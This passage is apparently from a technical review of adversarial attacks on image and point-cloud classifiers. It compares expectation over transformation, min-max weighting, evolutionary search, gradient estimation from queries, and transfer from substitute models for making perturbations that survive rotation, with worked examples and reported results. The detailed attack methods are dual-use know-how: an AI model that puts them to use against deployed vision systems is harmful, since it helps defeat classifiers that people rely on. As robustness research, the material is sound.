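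### Getting more from each sample

Sitawarin and colleagues also showed that plain EOT can be much weaker than the best available attack. They attacked a classifier that applies a random series of changes, such as noise, blur and distortion, to several copies of an image and averages its predictions. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the classifier correctly classified 89.0% of unperturbed images. EOT with a budget of 16/255 reduced this to 70.8%, and their improved attack reduced it to 6.3%.

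Among other changes, the improved attack uses a different loss. Plain EOT computes a loss for each transformed copy and averages the losses. The improved attack first averages the classifier's raw scores, then maximises the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one. With 200 steps, increasing the samples per step from 5 to 20 did not strengthen plain EOT (the classifier's accuracy was 74.8% with 5 and 76.1% with 20), but with the new loss it reduced accuracy from 70.7% to 62.5%.

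This loss suits a classifier that averages its own predictions, but it is less suited to making adversarial examples survive rotation. A classifier that receives the image at one angle does no averaging, and a large lead for the wrong label at some angles could outweigh failures at others in the loss. Averaging the scores also favours the same wrong label at every angle, which an untargeted attack does not need.

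Another change reduced the noise but added some bias. Within each step, the attacker applied the same types of transformation in the same order to every copy, and varied only their strength and whether each one was switched on. This alone took plain EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%. The measured variance of the gradient signs fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, but each sign is +1 or −1, so its variance is 1 minus the square of its mean, and the squared mean roughly doubled, from 0.03 to 0.06. Some of this extra agreement between the signs will be specific to the transformations chosen for the step.

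Momentum also had a large effect. The attacker follows a running total of the average gradients from each step, with older ones counting for less, rather than the latest one alone. If each step keeps 90% of the previous total, and the true gradient changes slowly, the noise variance in the resulting direction is about a nineteenth of that in a single step. Ten angles per step then give roughly the precision of 190, without sampling more angles. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the best fraction to keep varied between settings, so they combined several running totals with different fractions. Without the new loss, this combination lowered accuracy to 23%, but much more slowly than the full attack. The new loss without momentum lowered it only to 51%, even with an adjustment to how gradients pass back through the network.

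The improved attack may gain less over plain expectation over transformation (EOT) when the only transformation is rotation. It was tested on a mixture of transformations that differ in kind, so their gradients disagree a great deal, while rotations differ only in angle. Even on that mixture, the improvement on CIFAR-10 was modest, with accuracy at 33.8% under plain EOT and 29.9% under the improved attack.

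Xiang and colleagues try to avoid sampling. They assume that the gradient at a slightly transformed image is close to the gradient at the original, so the attacker needs to compute only one gradient and average rotated copies of it. In polar coordinates, which record each pixel's distance and direction from the centre, a rotation is a shift along the direction axis, so blurring the gradient along that axis gives the average. They report that their best method uses about 99% less computation than EOT and improves the success rate by 35.5% for combined shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

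The saving follows from the design, but the design relies on the strong assumption that the gradient stays in place while the image turns, as it would in a linear classifier. This becomes less plausible as the angle grows. An approximation to EOT's gradient would not normally succeed more often than EOT itself, so the higher success rate probably depends partly on the settings of the comparison.

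Step size also affects how much gradient noise disturbs the optimisation. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel value can reach the limit in four steps, and a few unrepresentative samples of angles can push it most of the way back. Smaller steps average out these swings but need a longer run. As *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) points out, averaging more samples improves the gradient estimate at the current image but gives no information about the gradient nearby, so a better estimate does not by itself justify a larger step.

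A common compromise is to start with large steps and shrink them. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) combines EOT and momentum with a step size that stays constant for the first tenth of the run and then falls smoothly to zero, reaching half its initial value at 55% of the run. The attacker should also complete the run rather than stop at the first wrong label, because one wrong label under one random transformation is weak evidence about the rest. Sitawarin and colleagues found that AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that usually stop at the first wrong label, left their Imagenette classifier at 85.5% accuracy even with ten samples per step.

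### Two demonstrations with rotation alone

Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* applies EOT only to rotation. A demonstration notebook for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) follows the guide with different settings. Both attack Inception v3 with guacamole as the target label.

| Setting | Athalye's guide | ART notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | Tabby cat | Tractor |
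| Angle range | 45° either way | 22.5° either way |
| Random angles per step | 10 | 10 |
| ℓ∞ budget | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Step size | 0.2 times the gradient | 2/255 |
| Steps | 300 | 30 |
| Rotated images processed | 3,000 | 300 |
| Ordinary attack for comparison | Budget 2/255, 100 steps | Budget 8/255, 30 steps |

In Athalye's run, the average of −log P over the ten sampled angles was 0.080 at step 50, which corresponds to a typical probability of 92% for guacamole. By step 300 it had fallen to 0.0023, or 99.8%, though it rose from 0.0035 to 0.0066 between steps 200 and 250. Some fluctuation is normal when every step uses ten new angles. He then plotted the probability of guacamole at 301 angles, 0.3 degrees apart, which is close enough that the plot would show even a fairly narrow range where the attack failed.

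His ordinary adversarial example lost the guacamole label when rotated by 22.5 degrees, but it was made with only a quarter of the perturbation budget and a third of the optimisation steps used for the EOT example. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of EOT from the effect of a stronger attack.

The ART notebook makes a fairer comparison on this point because it gives both attacks the same budget and number of steps. When the notebook rotated the ordinary example by 22.5 degrees, the classifier again labelled it a tractor with high confidence. The bar charts for the EOT example show guacamole with high confidence at −22.5, −5, 0, 5 and 22.5 degrees. However, EOT used ten times as much computation. The notebook also tested only one image at five angles, with gaps of up to 17.5 degrees between them, so it illustrates the method but doesn't measure its reliability.

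The notebook attaches the random rotation to the classifier during the attack, then tests on the same model without it. By default, the toolbox also applies the rotation to predictions, so a user could easily test with the attack's version by mistake and add a random rotation to every test angle.

### The experiment on 1,000 images

The main two-dimensional evidence for EOT covers many more images but mixes rotation with other changes. Athalye and colleagues took the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, picked a random target label for each, and attacked Inception v3. Every transformation combined five changes, each drawn uniformly from its range:

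- rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way
- scaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4
- a shift to any position within the frame
- lightening or darkening by up to 0.05, on a scale of 0 to 1
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1

They tested each finished image under 1,000 new random transformations.

| Share of transformations | Original images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| True label, mean | 70.0% | 0.9% |
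| True label, lowest to highest image | 0% to 100% | 0% to 18.2% |
| Target label, mean | 0.01% | 96.4% |
| Target label, lowest to highest image | 0% to 9.1% | 80.1% to 100% |

The success rate had a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points across images. With 1,000 tests per image, chance alone would produce a spread of only about 0.6 points at this success rate, so some images were harder to attack than others. But even the hardest image received its target label in four out of five tests. About 2.7% of the tests produced a label that was neither correct nor the target.

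One of the paper's sample images shows a weaker result. The attack was meant to make the classifier label a tiger cat as a tiger. Across four random transformations, the classifier gave tiger a probability of 54%, 84%, 22% and 79%, and in the third case it gave the true label, tiger cat, 59%.

The size of the perturbations is harder to judge. The reported average LAB distance is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, but the sample images have distances between 0.19 and 0.34, presumably on a different scale. Neither figure converts directly into an ℓ∞ budget such as 8/255. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that some of their perturbations are noticeable, although a person can still recognise the original object.

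The experiment applied all five changes together, so it has no success rate for rotation alone or for individual angles. Rotation alone would probably be easier, since Athalye and colleagues say that surviving turns of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller perturbation than surviving rotation, shifts and scaling together. The cause of the 3.6% of tests that missed the target is unknown. The misses might be spread evenly over the angles or come mostly from heavy noise, and they could even all lie within the outermost 0.8 degrees at each end of the range without changing the average.

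## Should the search aim at the average angle or the worst one?

EOT raises the average loss over the angle range, but that average can rise while the attack keeps failing at some angles. A given increase in loss counts the same whether the attack already works at that angle or still fails there. The search therefore uses most of the perturbation budget where the loss responds most strongly, often at the easy angles. An alternative is to maximise the loss at the angle where the attack is currently weakest. This has usually raised joint success, but with a small budget the attack can fail at angles where the average objective would have succeeded.

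### Two angles sharing one budget

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the attacker cares about two angles. The attack's score at each angle measures how far it has pushed the classifier towards a wrong label, and the attack succeeds at that angle if the score reaches 0.9. The gradients of the two scores with respect to the upright image are (3, 0) and (0, 1), so a perturbation δ = (a, b) scores 3a at the first angle and b at the second. The ℓ2 norm of δ can be at most 1.

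The average score is highest when δ points along the mean gradient, at about (0.95, 0.32). The first angle then scores 2.85, three times the score needed for the attack to succeed, and the second scores only 0.32. The lower of the two scores is highest when they are equal, at about (0.32, 0.95). Both are then 0.95, and the attack succeeds at both angles.

| What the search maximises | Scores with a budget of 1 | Scores with a budget of 0.9 |
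|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.85 and 0.32 (one success) | 2.56 and 0.28 (one success) |
| Lowest score | 0.95 and 0.95 (two successes) | 0.85 and 0.85 (none) |
| Average, counting each score only up to 0.9 | At least 0.90 at both (two successes) | 0.90 and 0.85 (one success) |

Success at both angles requires a budget of at least 0.949, the length of the vector (0.3, 0.9). Below that, the worst-case objective splits the budget so evenly that it fails at both angles, while the average objective still succeeds at one. The average objective needs a budget of 2.85 to succeed at both.

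The last row of the table uses a loss that saturates, meaning it stops rising once the attack has succeeded. The search gains nothing by pushing the first angle past 0.9, so it uses the rest of the budget on the second. In this example, the saturating loss matches the better of the other two objectives at both budgets. On a real network, an attacker may want to go somewhat past the point where the label changes, because some margin helps δ work at angles between those in the search.

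The type of budget also matters. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the attacker could set both pixel values to 1 and score 3 and 1 with no conflict.

### A weight for each transformation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2021), the published version of their 2019 paper, give each transformation a weight that changes during the search. Let Fᵢ(δ) be the attack's average loss under transformation i. Here a low loss means that the attack is doing well, the opposite of L in the earlier formulas. With K transformations, the attacker solves

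minimise over δ, maximise over w: Σ wᵢFᵢ(δ) − (γ/2) ‖w − 1/K‖²

where the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. The maximisation moves weight towards the transformations where the attack is weakest. The second term, the regulariser, penalises weights that differ from the equal share 1/K.

If γ is zero, all the weight goes to the single worst transformation. That choice can jump from one step to the next, which makes the search unstable and neglects the other transformations. If γ is very large, the weights stay equal and the method becomes EOT. In the two-angle example with a budget of 1, taking each loss as minus the score, γ has this effect:

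| γ | Weights | Scores | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 and 0.50 | 2.85 and 0.32 | 1 |
| 1.67 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 1.80 and 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.28 | 0.12 and 0.88 | 1.14 and 0.93 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.95 and 0.95 | 2 |

The algorithm, alternating projected gradient descent-ascent (APGDA), takes one step on δ and then one step on the weights:

1. Hold the weights fixed, move δ down the gradient of the weighted loss, and project it back into the budget.
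2. Hold δ fixed and replace w with Π[ w + β(F − γ(w − 1/K)) ], where F is the list of losses, β is a step size, and Π returns the weights to non-negative values that add up to 1.

Suppose the weights are equal, the scores are 2.85 and 0.32, and β is 0.1. The second step changes the weights to about 0.37 and 0.63, so the next step on δ gives more weight to the second angle. Wang and colleagues report that APGDA takes 1.31 times as long as PGD on the average loss.

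They also give a convergence result, which assumes that:

- each Fᵢ has an L-Lipschitz gradient, so that moving δ a given distance changes the gradient by at most L times that distance
- the set of allowed perturbations is convex and compact
- the step size for δ is at most 1/L, and β is below 1/γ.

APGDA then converges at a rate of O(1/T) over T steps to a first-order stationary point, where no small allowed change to δ or the weights improves the objective to first order.

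An ℓ∞ budget meets the second assumption, but networks built from ReLU units, including those in the transformation experiments below, don't strictly meet the first because their gradients jump. The proof also relies on the regulariser, so the guarantee doesn't cover the pure worst case, where γ is zero. Even where the guarantee holds, a stationary point can be a poor solution, and reaching one doesn't ensure that the attack survives many transformations.

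Aiming at the worst angle requires a separate weight for each angle, or for each narrow range of angles. Each Fᵢ can itself be an average over random settings of one transformation. If all rotations share a single weight, the method can favour rotation over cropping, for example, but it still averages over the angles.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues compared the two objectives on four small networks, using untargeted attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and 20 steps. They used the six versions of each image described earlier: the original, two flips, a crop, a brightness change and a gamma change.

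| Model | Joint success, average objective | Joint success, min-max | Accuracy on untransformed adversarial images, average objective | Accuracy on untransformed adversarial images, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55.88% | 60.03% | 10.80% | 12.14% |
| B | 72.21% | 77.43% | 5.49% | 6.22% |
| C | 56.51% | 63.58% | 7.66% | 8.51% |
| D | 61.13% | 67.49% | 8.00% | 9.19% |

Joint success rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. The attack became slightly weaker on the untransformed adversarial images but improved most on the harder copies. On model C, classifier accuracy on the horizontal flip fell from 21.88% to 14.75%.

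The average success rate rose too, by 0.6 to 1.4 points, even though the other attack aimed at the average. That attack maximised the average *loss*, and the loss Wang and colleagues used keeps increasing with the wrong label's lead until the lead reaches 50, far more than a label change requires.

The experiment used γ = 10, so it tested a compromise between the average and the worst case. The networks were also rather weak. Model A classified only 55.36% of unperturbed test images correctly, so some of its joint successes probably needed no perturbation. But this affects both objectives, so it can't easily explain the gain.

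This experiment did not include rotations by arbitrary angles, so its results are only indirect evidence about rotation. Wang and colleagues tested rotation more directly in an appendix to the 2019 version, where they added a fixed turn of 30 degrees clockwise. Under the average objective, adding this turn lowered joint success by about 7 points on every model. Min-max again did better, raising joint success from 49.24% to 52.31% on model A and from 49.67% to 55.37% on model C.

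The rotated copy contributed little to that gain. Accuracy on the rotated copy fell by only about 1 point, compared with 7 on model C's horizontal flip. Rotation was not the hardest transformation for any of the four models, so min-max was unlikely to favour it. When Wang and colleagues tested with random transformations, the gains shrank to between 1.7 and 3.2 points. They mention random turns of up to 10 degrees in the setup for this test but report no figures for rotation.

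### When the budget is too small

The trade-off is clearer in attacks on models trained to resist perturbations. Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, attacked such models with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. They used the same six versions of each image plus a rotation, and added a third, task-oriented objective of their own.

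| Success rate | Average objective | Min-max | Task-oriented |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, joint | 25.98% | 30.54% | 31.10% |
| CIFAR-10, average over the seven versions | 55.33% | 52.20% | 55.26% |
| CIFAR-10, rotated version | 49.93% | 45.97% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-100, joint | 56.19% | 59.75% | 60.88% |
| CIFAR-100, average over the seven versions | 76.23% | 75.72% | 76.71% |
| CIFAR-100, rotated version | 73.47% | 72.32% | 73.69% |

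On CIFAR-10, min-max raised joint success even though its success rate fell on six of the seven versions and stayed level on the other, so the successes must have become more concentrated in the same images. The two-angle example suggests how this can happen. On an image where the budget is large enough, the worst-case objective turns success on some versions into success on all of them. On a more resistant image, it divides its effort among the versions and fails on some where the average objective would have succeeded. Bui and colleagues do not break the results down by image, so this explanation is untested.

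Their task-oriented objective works much like the capped average in the example. At each step, it moves weight from the versions the classifier already mislabels to the others. The weights w minimise wᵀQw + λΩ(w). Q contains the dot products between the gradients of the different versions, so the first term favours a direction that improves all of them. Ω penalises weight on versions where the attack already succeeds, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. On CIFAR-10, this objective kept nearly all of the average success rate, and its joint success was only about half a point higher than that of min-max. On CIFAR-100, its lead in joint success was only 1.1 points.

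Without the penalty, joint success on CIFAR-10 fell to 21.25%, lower than with the plain average objective, because the search concentrated on the vertical flip.

Min-max can do worse when a single perturbation has to meet more requirements. In another experiment, Bui and colleagues added the same δ to every image in a group. With four CIFAR-10 images per group, min-max raised the average success rate from 37.52% to 50.13%, but with twenty it lowered the rate from 24.31% to 14.73%. Two angles of one photograph have more in common than two unrelated photographs, so an attacker could probably include more than twenty angles before min-max lowered the success rate. But it might well lower the rate if the perturbation budget is small and the angles cover a full turn.

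Results from Wang and colleagues also suggest that saturation accounts for part of the difference between the average and min-max objectives. They looked for perturbations that fooled four networks at once, and tested a version of the average objective that clipped each network's loss at 40. On the MNIST digits, the plain average fooled all four networks 48.17% of the time, the clipped average 71.54% and min-max 90.16%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 73.29%, 77.82% and 84.36%. Clipping therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the plain average and min-max on MNIST, and about two-fifths on CIFAR-10.

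Changing the weights during the search also seems to help. When Wang and colleagues fixed the weights at their final min-max values for a whole run, success on MNIST reached only 77.84%. Fixed weights of 0.10 and 0.90 would have been enough in the linear two-angle example, but on a real network the gradients change as δ grows, and a target that is hard at first may need less weight later.

### Searching for the worst rotation

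The most direct comparison on rotation uses 3D shapes rather than flat images. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Miao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) attacks networks that classify point clouds, which are sets of points sampled from an object's surface. Its method, maxima over transformation (MaxOT), searches for several transformations that undo the current attack, then adjusts the shape to work under them. It uses several because the loss has many separate peaks, and a single search could settle on a minor one. It chooses where each search starts by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the losses found so far and tries settings that look promising or uncertain.

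| Network | Success under rotations, EOT | Success under rotations, MaxOT |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 76.20% | 82.50% |
| PointNet++ | 74.28% | 84.14% |
| DGCNN | 65.72% | 72.40% |

Both methods changed the shapes by almost exactly the same amount, so larger changes do not explain MaxOT's advantage. The attacks were also targeted and used −log P, which saturates as the attack succeeds, so saturation alone does not remove the advantage of searching for bad rotations. Miao and colleagues say that MaxOT is more efficient because it needs fewer iterations, but each iteration includes a search that EOT does not need, so MaxOT may not use less computation overall.

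It is unclear how far this carries over to photographs. Rotating a point cloud moves the points without interpolation, and a 3D object can rotate about three axes. A flat image has only one angle to search, which should make the worst one easier to find. An attacker could test the current δ at every whole degree from −30 to 30 with 61 forward passes, then compute gradients only for the few angles where the attack is weakest.

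The search becomes harder when rotations are combined with shifts. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss over these combinations is too uneven for gradient methods to find the worst one reliably. When training classifiers to tolerate such changes, they drew ten random combinations and kept the most harmful. An attacker could instead keep the combination where δ works least well. If δ fails on 5% of the range, ten draws include a failure about 40% of the time, so a single step would often miss the failing region, but several hundred steps would almost certainly sample it.

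Other methods add to the average objective. *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2020) minimises both the mean and the standard deviation of the classifier's confidence across rotations. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) makes perturbations that have to work on many images, and argues that random sampling gives no estimate of how well they withstand transformations outside the sample. Its algorithm calculates probabilistic bounds on expected robustness over the whole region of transformations. The assumptions behind the bounds do not hold for every set of transformations it tests, although the perturbations became significantly more robust. The bounds also concern an average, so a perturbation could satisfy them and still fail throughout a narrow range of angles.

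## Can such perturbations be found without the model's gradients?

Such perturbations can be found without the model's gradients, although there is less evidence for this than for white-box attacks. An attacker who sees only the model's outputs can improve a set of perturbations by trial and error, or estimate the gradient by querying the model many times, submitting one image and reading the scores each time. The main rotation tests used one image for the first method and ten for the second. The attacker can also build the perturbation on a substitute model whose gradients are available, then use it against the real target. Experiments on this approach are much larger, but many of them measure success on other models rather than at other angles.

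### Evolving a set of perturbations

In *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono use an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations, combines and randomly alters them, and lets better candidates replace worse ones. It needs only the classifier's label and confidence for each image it tries. To make a perturbation survive rotation, the search minimises three quantities together:

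f₁(δ) = the mean of P(y | R_θ(x + δ)) over the sampled angles
f₂(δ) = the standard deviation of P(y | R_θ(x + δ)) over the same angles
f₃(δ) = ‖δ‖₁, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values

The mean is close to the objective of EOT. Suzuki and colleagues add the standard deviation because the mean can be low even if the classifier recovers at a few angles. For example, if the confidence in the true label is 0.02 at most angles but 0.90 on 1% of the range, the mean rises only from 0.02 to 0.029, while the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.088. In general, if the attack fails on a small share p of the angles, the standard deviation rises about 1/√p times as much as the mean.

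The deviation is useless on its own, since a perturbation that leaves the true label at 0.95 everywhere has a deviation of zero. It also penalises angles where the attack does unusually well. If the attack fails only over a narrow enough range of angles, both numbers stay low, so this objective is still weaker than optimising for the worst angle. The objective doesn't require evolution, since a white-box attacker could also add the deviation to the loss and differentiate it.

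The experiments use MOEA/D, an algorithm that splits a problem with several objectives into many subproblems with one objective each. Every subproblem has its own weights λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and minimises

g(δ) = the largest of λᵢ · |fᵢ(δ) − zᵢ|

where zᵢ is the lowest value of objective i found so far. One subproblem might care mostly about size and another mostly about the mean. In each generation, the algorithm selects some of the subproblems and does the following for each:

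1. It takes the subproblem's current perturbation, a, and picks two others, b and c, usually from the ten subproblems with the most similar weights.
2. In the crossover step, it goes through the pixel values and, with a set probability, replaces aₖ with aₖ + F(bₖ − cₖ), where F is a fixed factor. If the three values are +10, +4 and −6 and F is 0.5, the new value is +15.
3. In the mutation step, it sometimes adds a further random change.
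4. It rotates the new perturbed image, queries the classifier and computes the three objectives.
5. If the new perturbation does better on a nearby subproblem than the one stored there, it takes that place.

The differences between candidates provide some of the information a gradient would. If candidates b and c differ mainly in ways that helped one of them, adding their difference to candidate a is a better guess than adding random noise.

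### What a Pareto front shows

The search returns a set of perturbations, called the Pareto front, instead of a single one. A perturbation belongs to the front if no other candidate is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Within the front, the attacker can improve one objective only by making another worse.

Many evolutionary attacks combine the objectives into one number instead. In *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2019) minimise the loss for a target label plus β times the size of the perturbation, with β set to 1. They compare four algorithms and get the best results from CMA-ES, which learns which pixel changes tend to work together. Each run gives only one compromise between the objectives, and the attacker has to choose β before seeing the resulting trade-off.

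Running a weighted loss many times with different weights would reveal part of the front, but it can miss some of it. Take three perturbations:

| Perturbation | Mean confidence in the true label | Size, as a share of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.1 |

All three are on the front. A weighted sum selects A when the weight on confidence is above about 0.55 and C when it is below, so it never selects B. MOEA/D's formula can select B. The best values are 0.05 for confidence and 0.1 for size, and with equal weights the formula selects the candidate whose larger gap from these values is smallest. That gap is 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.75 for C.

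For rotation, the front could show how much larger a perturbation must be to lower the mean, and how much larger still it must be to work at every angle. Suzuki and colleagues plot their final front but examine only one perturbation from it and don't give its size.

### One frog at nine angles

Their rotation experiment attacks a single CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog. The classifier is a small convolutional network that they trained for ten epochs. The search covers rotations of up to 60 degrees either way and runs a population of 500 for 2,000 generations. It requires confidence in "frog" to be below 10% on the upright image and below 50% on average over the rotations.

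| Angle | Unperturbed: confidence in "frog" | Perturbed: confidence in "frog" | Perturbed: label given |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60° | 26.8% (labelled cat) | 1.0% | Cat |
| −45° | 20.9% (labelled cat) | 1.2% | Cat |
| −30° | 98.9% | 0.9% | Truck |
| −15° | 90.6% | 1.8% | Bird |
| 0° | 99.3% | 3.6% | Deer |
| 15° | 99.5% | 5.9% | Truck |
| 30° | 94.6% | 2.7% | Truck |
| 45° | 77.0% | 1.1% | Cat |
| 60° | 70.5% | 3.2% | Cat |

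The perturbed image is misclassified at all nine angles. But at −60 and −45 degrees the classifier already labelled the unperturbed frog a cat, so those two errors are not evidence that the perturbation works. The other seven are real successes, because the classifier gave "frog" at least 70% confidence before the perturbation was added. The "cat" labels at 45 and 60 degrees may be partly due to the same weakness, since the classifier also labels the clean frog "cat" when it is tilted steeply the other way.

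The nine confidences have a mean of 2.4% and a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. In a ten-class problem, the top label always has a confidence of at least 10%, so the attack can fail only where "frog" reaches that level. If the mean and standard deviation held for the whole range, Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how often a quantity can stray far above its mean, would limit such failures to about 4% of the range, or 5 degrees in total.

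Testing nine angles can't establish that the figures hold at the angles in between, though. The tested angles are 15 degrees apart, and rotating a 32×32 image by 15 degrees moves the pixels at the middle of each edge by about 4 pixels, far enough for a perturbation to fail and recover between tested angles. The paper also doesn't report which angles the search used. If they include the nine in the table, the test provides little evidence about other angles.

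Suzuki and colleagues did not test beyond 60 degrees. They also did not run EOT on the same image or repeat the search without the deviation, so it is unclear whether the second objective helped. The missing perturbation size also matters, because a perturbation that changes many pixels by large amounts would be expected to survive rotation. The starting population ranges from perturbations that change a few pixels by up to 200 steps out of 255 to ones that change nearly every pixel by up to 16. The experiment does establish that a search without gradients can fool one small network at seven quite different angles with a single perturbation.

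### What the search costs in queries

The paper gives no query count, but its selection rule allows an estimate. In each generation, the algorithm makes new candidates for only about a fifth of the population, or roughly 100. Over 2,000 generations that is 200,000 candidates, plus the 500 at the start. The classifier has to label every candidate at several angles, and the number of angles is the main unknown:

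| Rotated copies per candidate | Total queries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 million |
| 9 | 1.8 million |
| 25 | 5.0 million |
| 121 (every whole degree) | 24.3 million |

Nine copies would match the table of results and require nearly two million queries for one very small image. The attacker gets a front of perturbations, but one who needs only a single perturbation would make many queries for others they won't use.

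Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in their survey, *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, that a complete evaluation specifies the unit of cost, the total budget, the stopping condition and the number of independent runs. Independent runs matter because evolutionary search is random, so one good result could be luck.

Dong and colleagues also describe a shift towards evolutionary attacks that use only the model's predicted label, such as SparseEvo and EvoIBA. Suzuki and colleagues note that their method could work without confidence scores if its objectives were changed. For rotation, the attacker could minimise the number of angles at which the model still predicts the correct label. With nine angles, that count has only ten possible values, so the search could not detect most small improvements.

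### Estimating the gradient from outputs

A cheaper option is to estimate the gradient and then run PGD as usual. The best-known method is natural evolution strategies (NES), which, despite the name, improves a single perturbation rather than a population. The attacker draws n random patterns u₁, …, uₙ, adds a small multiple of each pattern to the current image, subtracts the same multiple, and compares the two losses. As *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) writes it, the estimate is

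ĝ = (1 / 2σn) Σ [ L(x′ + σuᵢ, y) − L(x′ − σuᵢ, y) ] uᵢ

where x′ is the current perturbed image and σ sets the size of the trial changes. Patterns that raise the loss count positively and patterns that lower it count negatively. Each pattern costs two queries.

The estimate is very rough. For a 299×299 colour image, which has about 268,000 pixel values, an estimate from 50 patterns has a cosine similarity of only about 0.014 with the true gradient (1 would be a perfect match). That is still about seven times the typical similarity for a random direction, and the errors partly cancel over many steps.

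*Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) combines NES with EOT over random rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. The test used ten ImageNet photographs, each with a random target label and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, which is about three times the common budget of 8/255 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The paper shows samples that keep the target label when rotated by up to 30 degrees. Ten images are too few to give a precise success rate, since even ten successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 74%.

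How the attacker combines angles with random patterns greatly affects the number of queries needed. Both queries in a pair should use the same angle. If a pattern changes the loss by 0.01 and moving from one angle to another changes it by 1, the difference in loss between two queries at different angles almost entirely reflects the change of angle.

Drawing a new angle for each pair is also better than trying each pattern at several angles. The largest source of error is the small number of patterns, so with a fixed number of queries, a new pattern reduces the error more than a second angle for an old one. Sampling angles this way adds no queries to a step. The attack still needs more queries overall, because the gradients at different angles partly cancel. If averaging over the range halves the length of the gradient, the attacker needs about four times as many pairs for the same relative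 accuracy.

As a rough example, 300 steps with 50 pairs each would take 30,000 queries. This is probably a small fraction of what the evolutionary search would need, although no experiment has compared the two methods on the same image and angle range.

Combining query-based gradient estimation with expectation over transformation (EOT) can take more model evaluations than necessary if software wrappers are simply nested. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents a wrapper for each. If a user put the gradient-estimation wrapper around the EOT one, each query would run the model on every sampled transformation, and the two queries in a pair could still receive different transformations.

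### Building the perturbation on a substitute model

Perturbations made on one model often fool others, an effect known as transfer. An attacker can therefore run a white-box attack on a substitute model and submit only the finished image to the target. A perturbation made this way may have to withstand a change of model and a change of angle together, and withstanding one doesn't guarantee withstanding the other.

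Duan, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing transferability of adversarial examples via rotation‐invariant attacks*, use what is essentially EOT with one random angle per step, which adds almost no computation to the usual attack. They rotate the image to make the perturbation depend less on the details of the substitute model, rather than to make it survive rotation. Added to existing attacks, the method raised the average success rate on six robustly trained models by 5.4% over the best earlier method. This result doesn't show how well the perturbations work when someone turns the image, because it only measures transfer between models.

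Xiang and colleagues measured both. Their gradient estimator, which replaces EOT's sampling with blurring, works as follows in each step:

1. Compute the gradient at the current upright image.
2. Blur it with a 15×15 Gaussian kernel, which approximates an average over small shifts.
3. Convert the result to polar coordinates and blur it again with a second 15×15 kernel, which approximates an average over small rotations and changes of scale.
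4. Convert it back and take a PGD step with its sign.

They support the approximation with a bound. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true average gradient is at least

1 − (c₁c₂)² / 2c₃²

where c₁ limits how fast the gradient changes as the image changes, c₂ is a limit on the average distance between the transformed images and the original, and c₃ is the shortest length either gradient can have. The bound is reassuring only for small transformations. Turning a photograph by 30 degrees changes its pixel values a great deal, so c₂ is large, and once c₁c₂ reaches 2c₃ the bound says only that the cosine is at least −1, which is always true.

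The experiments used 1,000 photographs and a budget of 16/255, with all perturbations generated using Inception v3. "Defended" refers to a model with ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples from other models to the training data. DIM is an existing attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient. The prefix "AI" marks versions that use the new estimator.

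| Attack | Inception v3, 0° | Inception v3, 30° | Inception v4, 0° | Inception v4, 30° | Defended, 0° | Defended, 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 56.8% | 24.8% | 36.8% | 6.3% | 17.6% |
| AI-PGD | 100% | 84.6% | 40.9% | 74.3% | 18.9% | 54.6% |
| DIM | 100% | 94.6% | 75.4% | 83.1% | 21.8% | 47.5% |
| AI-DIM | 99.9% | 95.3% | 72.6% | 90.6% | 39.2% | 74.6% |
| EOT | 82.3% | 82.4% | 50.3% | 51.6% | 10.2% | 9.6% |

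The Inception v3 columns measure survival under rotation alone, with no transfer to another model. The estimator raises PGD's success at 30 degrees from 56.8% to 84.6%, but adds almost nothing to DIM, which already reached 94.6% without using rotations. *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found a similar pattern in the average loss of 1,000 adversarial examples on Inception v3. As the images were rotated, the loss fell sharply for a basic iterative attack but slowly for DIM. Some of the ability to survive rotation evidently comes from making the perturbation less fragile in general.

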